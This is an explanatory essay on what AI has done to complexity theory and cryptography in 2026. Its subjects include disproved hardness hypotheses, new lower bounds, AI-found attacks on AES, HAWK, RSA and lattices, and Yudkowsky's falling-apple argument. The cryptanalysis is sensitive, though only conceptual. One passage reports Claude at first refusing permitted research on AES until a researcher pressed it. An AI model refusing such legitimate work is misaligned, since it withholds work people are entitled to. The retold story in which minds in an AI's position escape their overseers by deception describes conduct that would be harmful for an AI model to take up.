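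How the two hypotheses were disproved matters more than the size of the saving. For years, researchers had shown that other problems were hard by translating 3SUM or shortest paths into them. One of these problems was deciding whether each link in a sparse network belongs to a triangle. But a translation from A to B also provides a way to solve A if B turns out to be easy. Claude found a faster way to solve a lopsided version of the triangle problem, in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the others. It adapted a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers, leaving out the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar ideas with other methods, without success. The existing translations then turned Claude's result into faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and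 many other problems.

Mathematicians had also proved that any algorithm for 3SUM needs about n² steps if it can only test the signs of simple sums of three of the numbers. Those theorems, which had seemed to be obstacles, are still true, but they don't apply to the new algorithm because it uses other operations. A proved limit on computation always concerns a particular set of allowed operations, and it is worth checking which ones before relying on the limit.

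On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of colours and each rule links two variables, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a program can easily find it by guessing the colour of one variable, following the rules to the rest, and trying another colour if they clash. The conjecture concerns puzzles that no colouring solves perfectly. When there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than one per cent.

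The conjecture implies limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to many problems. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast algorithm that always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, in messages that Aaronson quotes, reports that OpenAI's paper also proves this hardness result directly, along with those for a large family of other problems. These limits on approximation now depend on only one unproved assumption, P ≠ NP.

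### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with at most three switches in each condition, and is stronger than P ≠ NP. It holds that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of switches. Under the hypothesis, a better algorithm might make c smaller, but never zero.

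The new algorithms take about

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The number multiplying n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false. But it shrinks extraordinarily slowly. Even if C were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent would fall to half of n only when n reached 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

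The real constants are much worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* calculates how large a problem must be before the algorithm's proved running time beats the best older methods. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as switches, Anthropic's original version beats them only above 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions, or roughly 10¹⁰¹⁹². The paper's improvements lower this to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶. For general 3-SAT, the paper's improved estimate is a number of switches with about 2.6 billion digits. OpenAI's main algorithm uses only brute force until the number of switches is even larger. The paper also shows, using a simplified estimate of the running time, that even with better bookkeeping, no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan as Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

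Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice. The refutation also doesn't give faster algorithms for many other hard problems. Fortnow's example in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) is the travelling salesman problem, whose best general algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. One can translate that problem into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

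Researchers had derived hundreds of other lower bounds from the hypothesis, and its failure didn't show that those bounds were false. Brunner and colleagues found that many of them survive in a slightly weaker form if one assumes the older Satisfiability Hypothesis instead. One example is the task of colouring the points of an arbitrary network with three colours so that no two linked points match. For a network of n points, the failed hypothesis ruled out any method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.99.

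People have also begun to understand the result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). They say the main ideas are their own, and they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and develop them.

### November 2026: AI proves new lower bounds

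Finding a faster algorithm takes one good idea, but proving a lower bound requires ruling out every faster algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers had made little progress on such bounds for decades when AI models proved several in late November.

The first was VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on 23 November. It compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them instead of adding them. For a three-by-three table that holds the digits 1 to 9 in order, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, 2026).

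The subtractions allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a shortcut for the permanent. If the table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 everywhere else, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no shortcut exists for computing the permanent of a matrix using only addition and multiplication, even if intermediate results are reused. This conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is now a theorem. Anthropic's proof shows that an n-by-n permanent needs at least about 2^(a(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant a, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). OpenAI's slightly weaker bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

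The best known method still takes about 2ⁿ operations, vastly more than this bound. If a were 1, the bound for a table of 1,024 rows and columns would be about three million operations, or three for each number in the table. The best known method would need about 2¹⁰²⁴. Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs end with diagonalisation, the trick of building something that contradicts its own description. Turing used it on the halting problem.

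VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP, because real programs can also work on the individual bits of a number. Gil is right that it's hard to see how working on the bits would help compute the permanent. But a fast way to find one solution might not give a fast way to count them all, so Gil goes slightly too far in concluding that if P = NP, some method that uses the bits must make the permanent easy to compute.

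The following day OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the work in training and running neural networks. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n tables in about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and later work brought it to around 2.37. OpenAI's October release had cut it to 9/4, or 2.25. The new paper proves that no one, not even a superintelligence, can lower it further, as Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Many experts had expected the true exponent to be 2. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constants, the schoolbook method takes 10¹² steps, an exponent of 2.25 gives 10⁹, and an exponent of 2 would have given 10⁸. AI chips mostly use the schoolbook method because it suits the hardware, so there may be room for improvement in practice.

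Another paper from that release gives matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. OpenAI also announced a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of making the best use of limited resources when every cost and constraint is a simple sum. Polynomial-time methods have existed since 1979, but the maximum number of steps they guarantee grows with the number of digits in the data. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, that maximum depends only on the number of quantities and constraints. The researcher Sophie Huiberts counted finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation. Businesses already solve very large linear programmes every day, so the theoretical gain may make little difference to them.

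Sometimes there is little or no room left for a faster method. Aaronson describes a new method by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, with its main ideas from an AI model, for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network. No method can do fundamentally better, because just reading the input takes that long. The best previous method was already so close to this limit that users would hardly notice the difference.

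### How much to trust a conjectured limit

The events of that autumn are poor evidence either that hard problems are safe from AI or that they will all turn out to be easy. Of Gasarch's four favourite assumptions, three were false and the Unique Games Conjecture was true. Each false assumption claimed that an exact growth rate could never be improved, and AI improved each rate by a tiny margin. Gasarch suggests replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with the claim that no algorithm beats n^1.5, but jokes that an AI will then find one that takes n^1.499999.

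The evidence for the three had also been weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP. Gasarch observed in an old note that 3SUM was equivalent to only 15 or 20 other problems, so a faster algorithm for it would not have overturned much. The main argument was that many clever people had tried and failed, which is less convincing once a new kind of mathematician arrives. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody was likely to disprove the Unique Games Conjecture or the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the near future. The forecast was reasonable and held for ten years, but the strong form was disproved in October 2026, along with the ordinary one.

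P versus NP is still open. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP was 97 per cent before the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, 95 per cent afterwards, and 96 per cent once VP ≠ VNP was proved. Neither result bears directly on the question, since the new 3-SAT algorithms are nowhere near polynomial time and the new lower bound applies only to computations that use addition and multiplication. On 25 November, after the matrix multiplication result, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow disagrees. On 3 December he advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. A month earlier he had written that it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with alone. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, discusses the new proofs on the Riemann Hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations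 but mentions none for P versus NP.

A proof that P ≠ NP would change little about what an AI could do, because SAT solvers, approximation and changing the problem would all work as before. A proof that P = NP might not change much either. If the fastest algorithm took n¹⁰⁰ steps, an input of size two would take about 10³⁰ steps. A practical algorithm would matter more, though perhaps less than it once would have. In theory, P = NP would give a fast way to find any proof that isn't too long, and Fortnow used to count this among its great benefits. AI models now find such proofs without it. He asks what people could do with P = NP, besides breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

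## Could it break strong encryption?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Breaking it is a fair test of what intelligence can do from a computer alone, because the attacker already has the scrambled message and a public description of the method, and needs no laboratory. A superintelligence certainly could not break the one-time pad, an old method, and very probably could not break a modern cipher with a long key. It is much less certain that the systems strangers use to exchange keys over the internet would resist it, and in 2026 AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

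### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a key made of random letters, as long as the message, that the sender and receiver share in advance and use only once. To encrypt, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25. Suppose the message is YES and the key is QJT. Y (24) plus Q (16) makes 40, which becomes 14, or O. The other two letters become N and L, so the sender transmits ONL. The receiver subtracts the key and gets YES.

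An eavesdropper who intercepts ONL can try all 26³ = 17,576 keys. Here are three of the results:

| Key tried | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| QJT | YES |
| BZP | NOW |
| XTY | RUN |

The full list contains every possible three-letter string exactly once. Because the sender picked the key at random, every key is equally likely, so ONL gives no reason to favour YES over RUN. An eavesdropper who thought beforehand that the answer was 70 per cent likely to be YES should still think so after seeing ONL. The mathematician Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security, and it holds against unlimited computing power because the intercepted text contains no information about which three-letter message was sent.

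Shannon also proved that this kind of secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages, since otherwise an eavesdropper could try every key and rule out any message that never came up. To send a gigabyte, people must first deliver a gigabyte of random key by some safe route, and they must never reuse it. If two messages are encrypted with the same key, subtracting one encrypted message from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the originals, from which a codebreaker can often recover both. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages of the 1940s this way, because the Soviets had printed duplicates of some of the pads.

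### Trying every key

Most encryption uses a short key to protect a large amount of data. The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001. Its keys are usually 128 or 256 bits long. AES is symmetric, meaning that the sender and receiver use the same key.

With so short a key, a few dozen encrypted characters of ordinary English usually give an eavesdropper enough information to identify the key, because every wrong key turns the text into gibberish. Only the amount of computation needed to find the right key protects the message.

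A machine that only counted through 2¹²⁸ keys, erasing one bit per key at the Landauer limit (about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature), would use about 10¹⁸ joules, or 270 terawatt-hours. Data centres use nearly twice that in a year, so the Landauer limit alone doesn't make a 128-bit key safe. But testing a key takes far more energy than counting it. If a purpose-built chip could test each key with a ten-billionth of a joule, the search would take as much electricity as data centres would use in about 19 billion years at their current rate.

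Just counting through 2²⁵⁶ keys would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun would need about 3 × 10²² years to emit that much energy, or about two trillion times the present age of the universe. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would supply less than a billionth of the energy needed.

An attacker could reduce these figures a little. On average the right key turns up halfway through the search, and a computer at three degrees above absolute zero would need only a hundredth of the energy. A perfectly reversible computer could in principle avoid Landauer's minimum energy use altogether, but it would still need time. A reversible version of Lloyd's imagined computer, with the mass of the Earth and one bit on each atomic nucleus, would take about 60,000 years just to count to 2²⁵⁶.

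### Shortcuts

All of this applies only to brute force. Nobody knows how to prove that any practical cipher, including AES, has no mathematical shortcut. The evidence against a shortcut in AES is that cryptographers have tried to break it for 25 years and failed.

AI has begun to add to that evidence. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack stores intermediate results in an enormous table and looks them up instead of recalculating them. One stage had required the attacker to try 256 possible values, but Claude found a way to fingerprint the data that gives the same result whichever value is right, so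 the attacker no longer has to guess.

Even so, the attacker must first get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs, about 4 × 10³¹, which is completely impractical. Nobody has broken the full ten rounds.

At first Claude would not work on the problem, replying that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. The discovery then took about a week and cost roughly $100,000. Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was right.

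Less famous ciphers did worse. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and finds the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack doesn't extend to the full cipher, and Anthropic was still working out its exact limits when it announced the result. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a cipher as strong merely because few people have found anything wrong with it.

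An 800-fold speed-up is small compared with the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys of the longer version of AES. A superintelligence might find a much better attack, and no theorem rules that out. But AES doesn't rest on a neat algebraic problem of the kind that has been solved in other encryption systems, and its designers could add rounds with little extra computation if attacks improved.

### What a quantum computer would change

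In 1996 Lov Grover found a faster way to search with a quantum computer, a machine that can hold many possibilities in combination. The computer starts with every key equally represented. Each step makes measuring the result slightly more likely to give the right key, and with N keys, about √N steps make it almost certain. This would reduce a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys to roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. Other researchers proved that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better if it can only test keys and a failed test gives no clue to the right one.

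| | 128-bit key | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Possible keys | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Least energy to count them at room temperature | 270 terawatt-hours | 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules |
| Steps with Grover's algorithm | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Time at a billion steps a second | 460 years | 8 × 10²¹ years |

A billion steps a second is a generous assumption, because each step has to run the whole cipher on a quantum computer. The steps also have to run one after another, so extra machines help less than in an ordinary search. To go 100 times faster, an attacker needs 10,000 machines. Finding a 128-bit key in one year would take about 210,000 machines, each far beyond anything that exists. Doubling the key length to 256 bits is an easy defence. Stern (2026), in a conference presentation, lists AES-256 among the quantum-resistant algorithms that the US government approves for its national security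 systems.

### Public-key encryption

Two people can use a symmetric cipher only if they already share a secret key. Public-key encryption removes that requirement. A bank, for example, publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a matching private key that decrypts it. A browser and a website often use the public-key system only to agree on an AES key, and then use AES to encrypt the data they exchange.

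No public-key system can be as secure as a one-time pad. The public key determines the private one, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could generate pairs of keys until one matched the public key. The system is therefore secure only if finding the private key takes too long.

For RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in the 1970s, that calculation is finding the two prime numbers that someone has multiplied together. If the primes are 3 and 11, the public key is their product, 33, together with another number, here 3. To send the number 4, you raise it to the power 3, which gives 64, and transmit the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The owner of the key knows both primes, so they can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and then find the number 7, which leaves a remainder of 1 when you multiply it by 3 and divide by 20. Raising 31 to the power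 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can do the same. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that a practical way to factor real RSA keys would reveal the private key even if the software had no mistakes. Real keys usually have 2,048 bits, or 617 digits, and nobody has proved that factoring them is hard.

The fastest known practical method for factoring large numbers is the number field sieve, according to *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026). Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used Claude to adapt existing sieve software to graphics chips and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit public challenge number. This took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 chips running together, according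 to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Another record had been set 16 days earlier, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

By the usual formula for the sieve, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, and factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much, which would be about a trillion GPU-years. Better software and more chips won't make up that difference, but a better algorithm could.

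Algorithms for attacking encryption improved somewhat in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. One makes it easier to forge a digital signature, which shows who sent a message, and the other makes it easier to factor the keys. Keys of this length are already obsolete, though some old systems still use them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these attacks.

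The other common public-key systems use elliptic curves, which have a rule for adding two points to get a third. By repeated doubling, a computer can quickly add a point to itself k times even if k has 77 digits, but nobody knows a quick way to recover k from the result. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best published general method for an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, and websites, messaging apps and cryptocurrencies rely on them.

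### Shor's algorithm

A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way to turn factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 33, take the powers of 5 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 33:

5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1

After that the list repeats, so its period is 10. Half of 10 is 5, and the fifth number in the list is 23. The numbers on either side of it are 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24, which shares the factor 3. Some starting numbers give nothing useful, and then you pick another.

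No known method lets an ordinary computer find the period for a 617-digit number in a reasonable time. A quantum computer can find it in polynomial time by processing a huge range of powers together and making the wrong periods cancel out, as overlapping waves can. A similar method recovers k on an elliptic curve.

Anyone with a suitable quantum computer would need to invent little else to break RSA or elliptic-curve encryption. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), which describes a framework for AI agents to write trustworthy quantum algorithms, includes theorems about complete attack programs. One program, given a 2,048-bit RSA number that meets mild conditions, returns a prime factor with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Another recovers the secret number on P-256, a standard elliptic curve, with the same minimum probability. These systems are therefore protected from Shor's algorithm only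 by a practical limit, the lack of a big enough quantum computer.

### The post-quantum standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already standardised public-key systems that should resist quantum computers. The main two, both based on lattices, are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, made by adding a few arrows in every whole-number combination. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2024) describes the hard problem as finding the shortest repeating step in a large, random-looking lattice. You could do this by eye for a two-dimensional lattice drawn on paper, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds of dimensions.

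ML-KEM relies on a related problem about equations. Two exact equations, such as 3a + 5b = 21 and a + b = 5, are enough to find a and b, and the same algebra works with hundreds of unknowns. If someone adds a small random error to each equation, the algebra multiplies and combines the errors until they hide the answer.

People have been less sure about lattices than about AES. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum attack on lattice problems, and readers found an error in it about a week later. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. In about 60 hours, Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that experts had missed in two years of review. The attack cut the work needed to recover a key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still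 impractical to attack, but users would have to double the key size to regain the expected security. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026).

HAWK was only a candidate, so no deployed system depended on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at this work, provided that it doesn't undermine all the hard problems.

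On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the standards themselves, an algorithm for problems on structured lattices. These lattices have a repeating pattern that allows shorter keys, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use them. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n to the power log n, which is far less than exponential time once n is large enough. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones against the actual standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version.

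This is partly because the attack gains its advantage as each structured block of the lattice gets bigger, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix the block size at 256 and use more blocks to reach higher security. The panel expects the attack to improve soon, though, and doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these are only slightly faster than exponential.

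Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG recommends carrying on with the new standards, combining systems based on different mathematics, and designing software so that people can replace one algorithm quickly. This seems sensible, because breaking older public-key systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires.

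### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices issued a joint statement. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that these advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance tells operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods the government has not approved, including some that protect websites, sign software and secure cryptocurrencies. The guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken these methods. It leaves the lattice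 standards unchanged and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in anyone's software, so they have always existed. According to the companies, the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

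The companies are withholding the names of the algorithms, their own methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave some independent support. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat. As further evidence, both companies have brought forward their switch to post-quantum systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

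*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) concludes from the available evidence that the mathematical foundations of digital security are not crumbling. Shafi Goldwasser won a Turing Award for helping to found the theory of cryptography, and also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She welcomes careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. She also suggests that AI could help establish fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system. That is possible, but the lower bounds that AI proved in November do not yet make any common cipher provably secure.

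Replacing an algorithm takes far longer than finding a flaw in one. Claude took 60 hours to find a flaw in HAWK, while a presidential order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the new systems, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important ones. Replacement also doesn't protect old messages, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a computer used RSA to send an AES-256 key, an attacker who recorded the exchange and later breaks RSA gets the AES key without spending the 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules needed to try every key.

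### What P = NP would change

A program can easily check a guessed key by decrypting some text and testing whether the result makes sense. If P = NP, the key could therefore be found in polynomial time. This applies to AES, RSA, elliptic curves, lattices and digital signatures. The one-time pad would remain secure, because there is no way to check which message is the right one.

Croucher imagines almost every digital lock springing open at once if the proof came with a workable method (*Pope Francis Saw the ‘Gates of Hell.’*, 2026). Knodel stresses that the effect would depend on how efficient the method was (*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, 2026). If finding an n-bit key took n¹⁰ steps, a 256-bit key would take 2⁸⁰ steps. A gigawatt of H100 chips could do that in about 15 minutes if each step were a single operation. At n²⁰ steps, the same chips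 would need 3 × 10¹⁹ years. At n³² steps, the method would be no faster than brute force, because 256³² equals 2²⁵⁶, the number of possible keys.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that encryption is safe either, because it would concern only the worst case, and a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key. Factoring could still be easy, because nobody has shown that it is one of the hardest problems in NP, and most experts doubt that it is one.

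In a possible middle case, which the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo named Minicrypt in 1995, symmetric ciphers and digital signatures work but public-key encryption is impossible. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that public-key encryption depends on shaky assumptions that AI might overturn. If it did, people could still keep secrets from a superintelligence, but they would have to share keys beforehand, perhaps in person or through an organisation they trusted. That would be a serious loss for online shopping and private messaging, and a smaller one for an army that already delivers keys by courier.

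### Ways around a sound cipher

An attacker who wants a secret rarely has to break the cipher. From 2006 to 2008, a mistake in the Debian version of Linux meant its security software could generate only about 32,768 different keys of each common type and size. A laptop could try them all, however long the keys were. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found faults in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. In those cases, programmers had made errors in applying sound mathematics.

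Keys can also leak. A computer has to hold the key in its memory to use it, so someone who breaks into the computer can copy it, or read the message after the owner has decrypted it. A one-time pad also fails if someone copies it from the drawer or disk that holds it.

People can also give secrets away. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts* (2026) relays a warning from US agencies about attackers linked to Russian intelligence who were targeting users of messaging apps, including officials, soldiers, politicians and journalists. The attackers used phishing, or tricking people into handing over access. If someone lets an attacker into an account, the app decrypts the messages for the attacker too.

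## How much can be inferred from very little data?

An attacker with an encrypted message usually has enough information to identify the key, but not enough computing power to find it. Someone trying to learn how the world works can have plenty of computing power but too few observations. People have argued for years about how few observations a superintelligence would need, often using the example of a falling apple.

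### The webcam and the apple

The apple comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, sending one bit a second for about seven weeks, or 4,194,304 bits in total. People in this world have an average IQ of 140, and they get ten years to think before the next batch arrives. They work out that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and they use later pictures to infer roughly what laws the objects obey. The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings who are probably running our universe as a simulation, so the humans are in the position of an AI.

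Yudkowsky uses a story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, and might guess it from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. At the third frame, the theory would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's, and the AI would not have concluded that it was true.

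The story makes fairly cautious claims about what thought can do. After the first picture, the best minds on Earth work for years but can't decide between two theories until the second picture rules one out. The humans take over their creators' world by getting internet access, reading the aliens' physics papers and tricking someone into mixing chemicals, not by studying pictures.

### The ideal reasoner

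Yudkowsky compares human scientists with an ideal called Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power −L, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data come in, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to those data. Its forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

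Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million zeros have a low K because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Weighting hypotheses by K puts a number on how strongly to prefer simpler explanations. If one theory takes 100 bits to write and another takes 110, the shorter one starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Ten observations that are each twice as probable under the longer theory would make the two theories equally likely.

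Solomonoff proved that this method learns quickly. Suppose that some computable process μ generates the bits, possibly with chance involved. Let e be the gap between the probability the method gives to the next bit being 1 and the true probability. Then, over an endless sequence of bits,

expected total of e² ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2

In the proof, the true process starts with a weight of at least 2 to the power −K(μ). No weight can exceed 1, so the true process's weight can double at most K(μ) times. Each forecast that is off by e adds at least 2e²/ln 2 doublings on average, so large errors must eventually stop.

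If μ takes 10,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 3,500. On average, the method would then make at most about 350,000 forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more, however long it ran. A single uncompressed frame from a basic 640-by-480 webcam, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 7.4 million bits. A real scene would take far more than 10,000 bits to describe, but the theorem supports Yudkowsky's view that the limit on learning is far above what people achieve.

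Solomonoff induction supports the claim about the apple less well. No program can carry it out, because that would require solving the halting problem, so a real machine can only approximate it. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every K by at most a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters after a billion observations, but with only three frames it can change how the theories rank. The theorem also guarantees only good forecasts, and a reasoner can make those without finding the right law.

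In this scheme, every computable theory, including general relativity, is a candidate before anyone switches the camera on. The claim is therefore substantial only if the frames make general relativity probable enough to act on.

### Three frames in numbers

A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second, so the third frame comes a fifteenth of a second after the first. If an apple starts to fall at the first frame, it has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third. At the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are on the order of one part in a billion. The table compares these corrections with some other effects, assuming that each pixel covers a millimetre.

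| Effect by the third frame | Distance | In pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The apple's fall | 2.2 cm | 22 |
| A gentle breeze | 0.4 mm | 0.4 |
| General relativity's correction | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ m | 0.000000015 |
| The pull of another apple half a metre away | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ m | 0.00000000006 |

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide, so the correction is about a seventh of an atom's width. Even a camera sharp enough to see it wouldn't help, because a tiny change in the assumed strength of gravity would have the same effect on the fall.

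Three frames can't even show that the apple accelerates steadily. Any three heights are consistent with steady acceleration, because the starting height, starting speed and acceleration can be chosen to match them. Testing for steady acceleration takes at least four frames.

### titotal's objections

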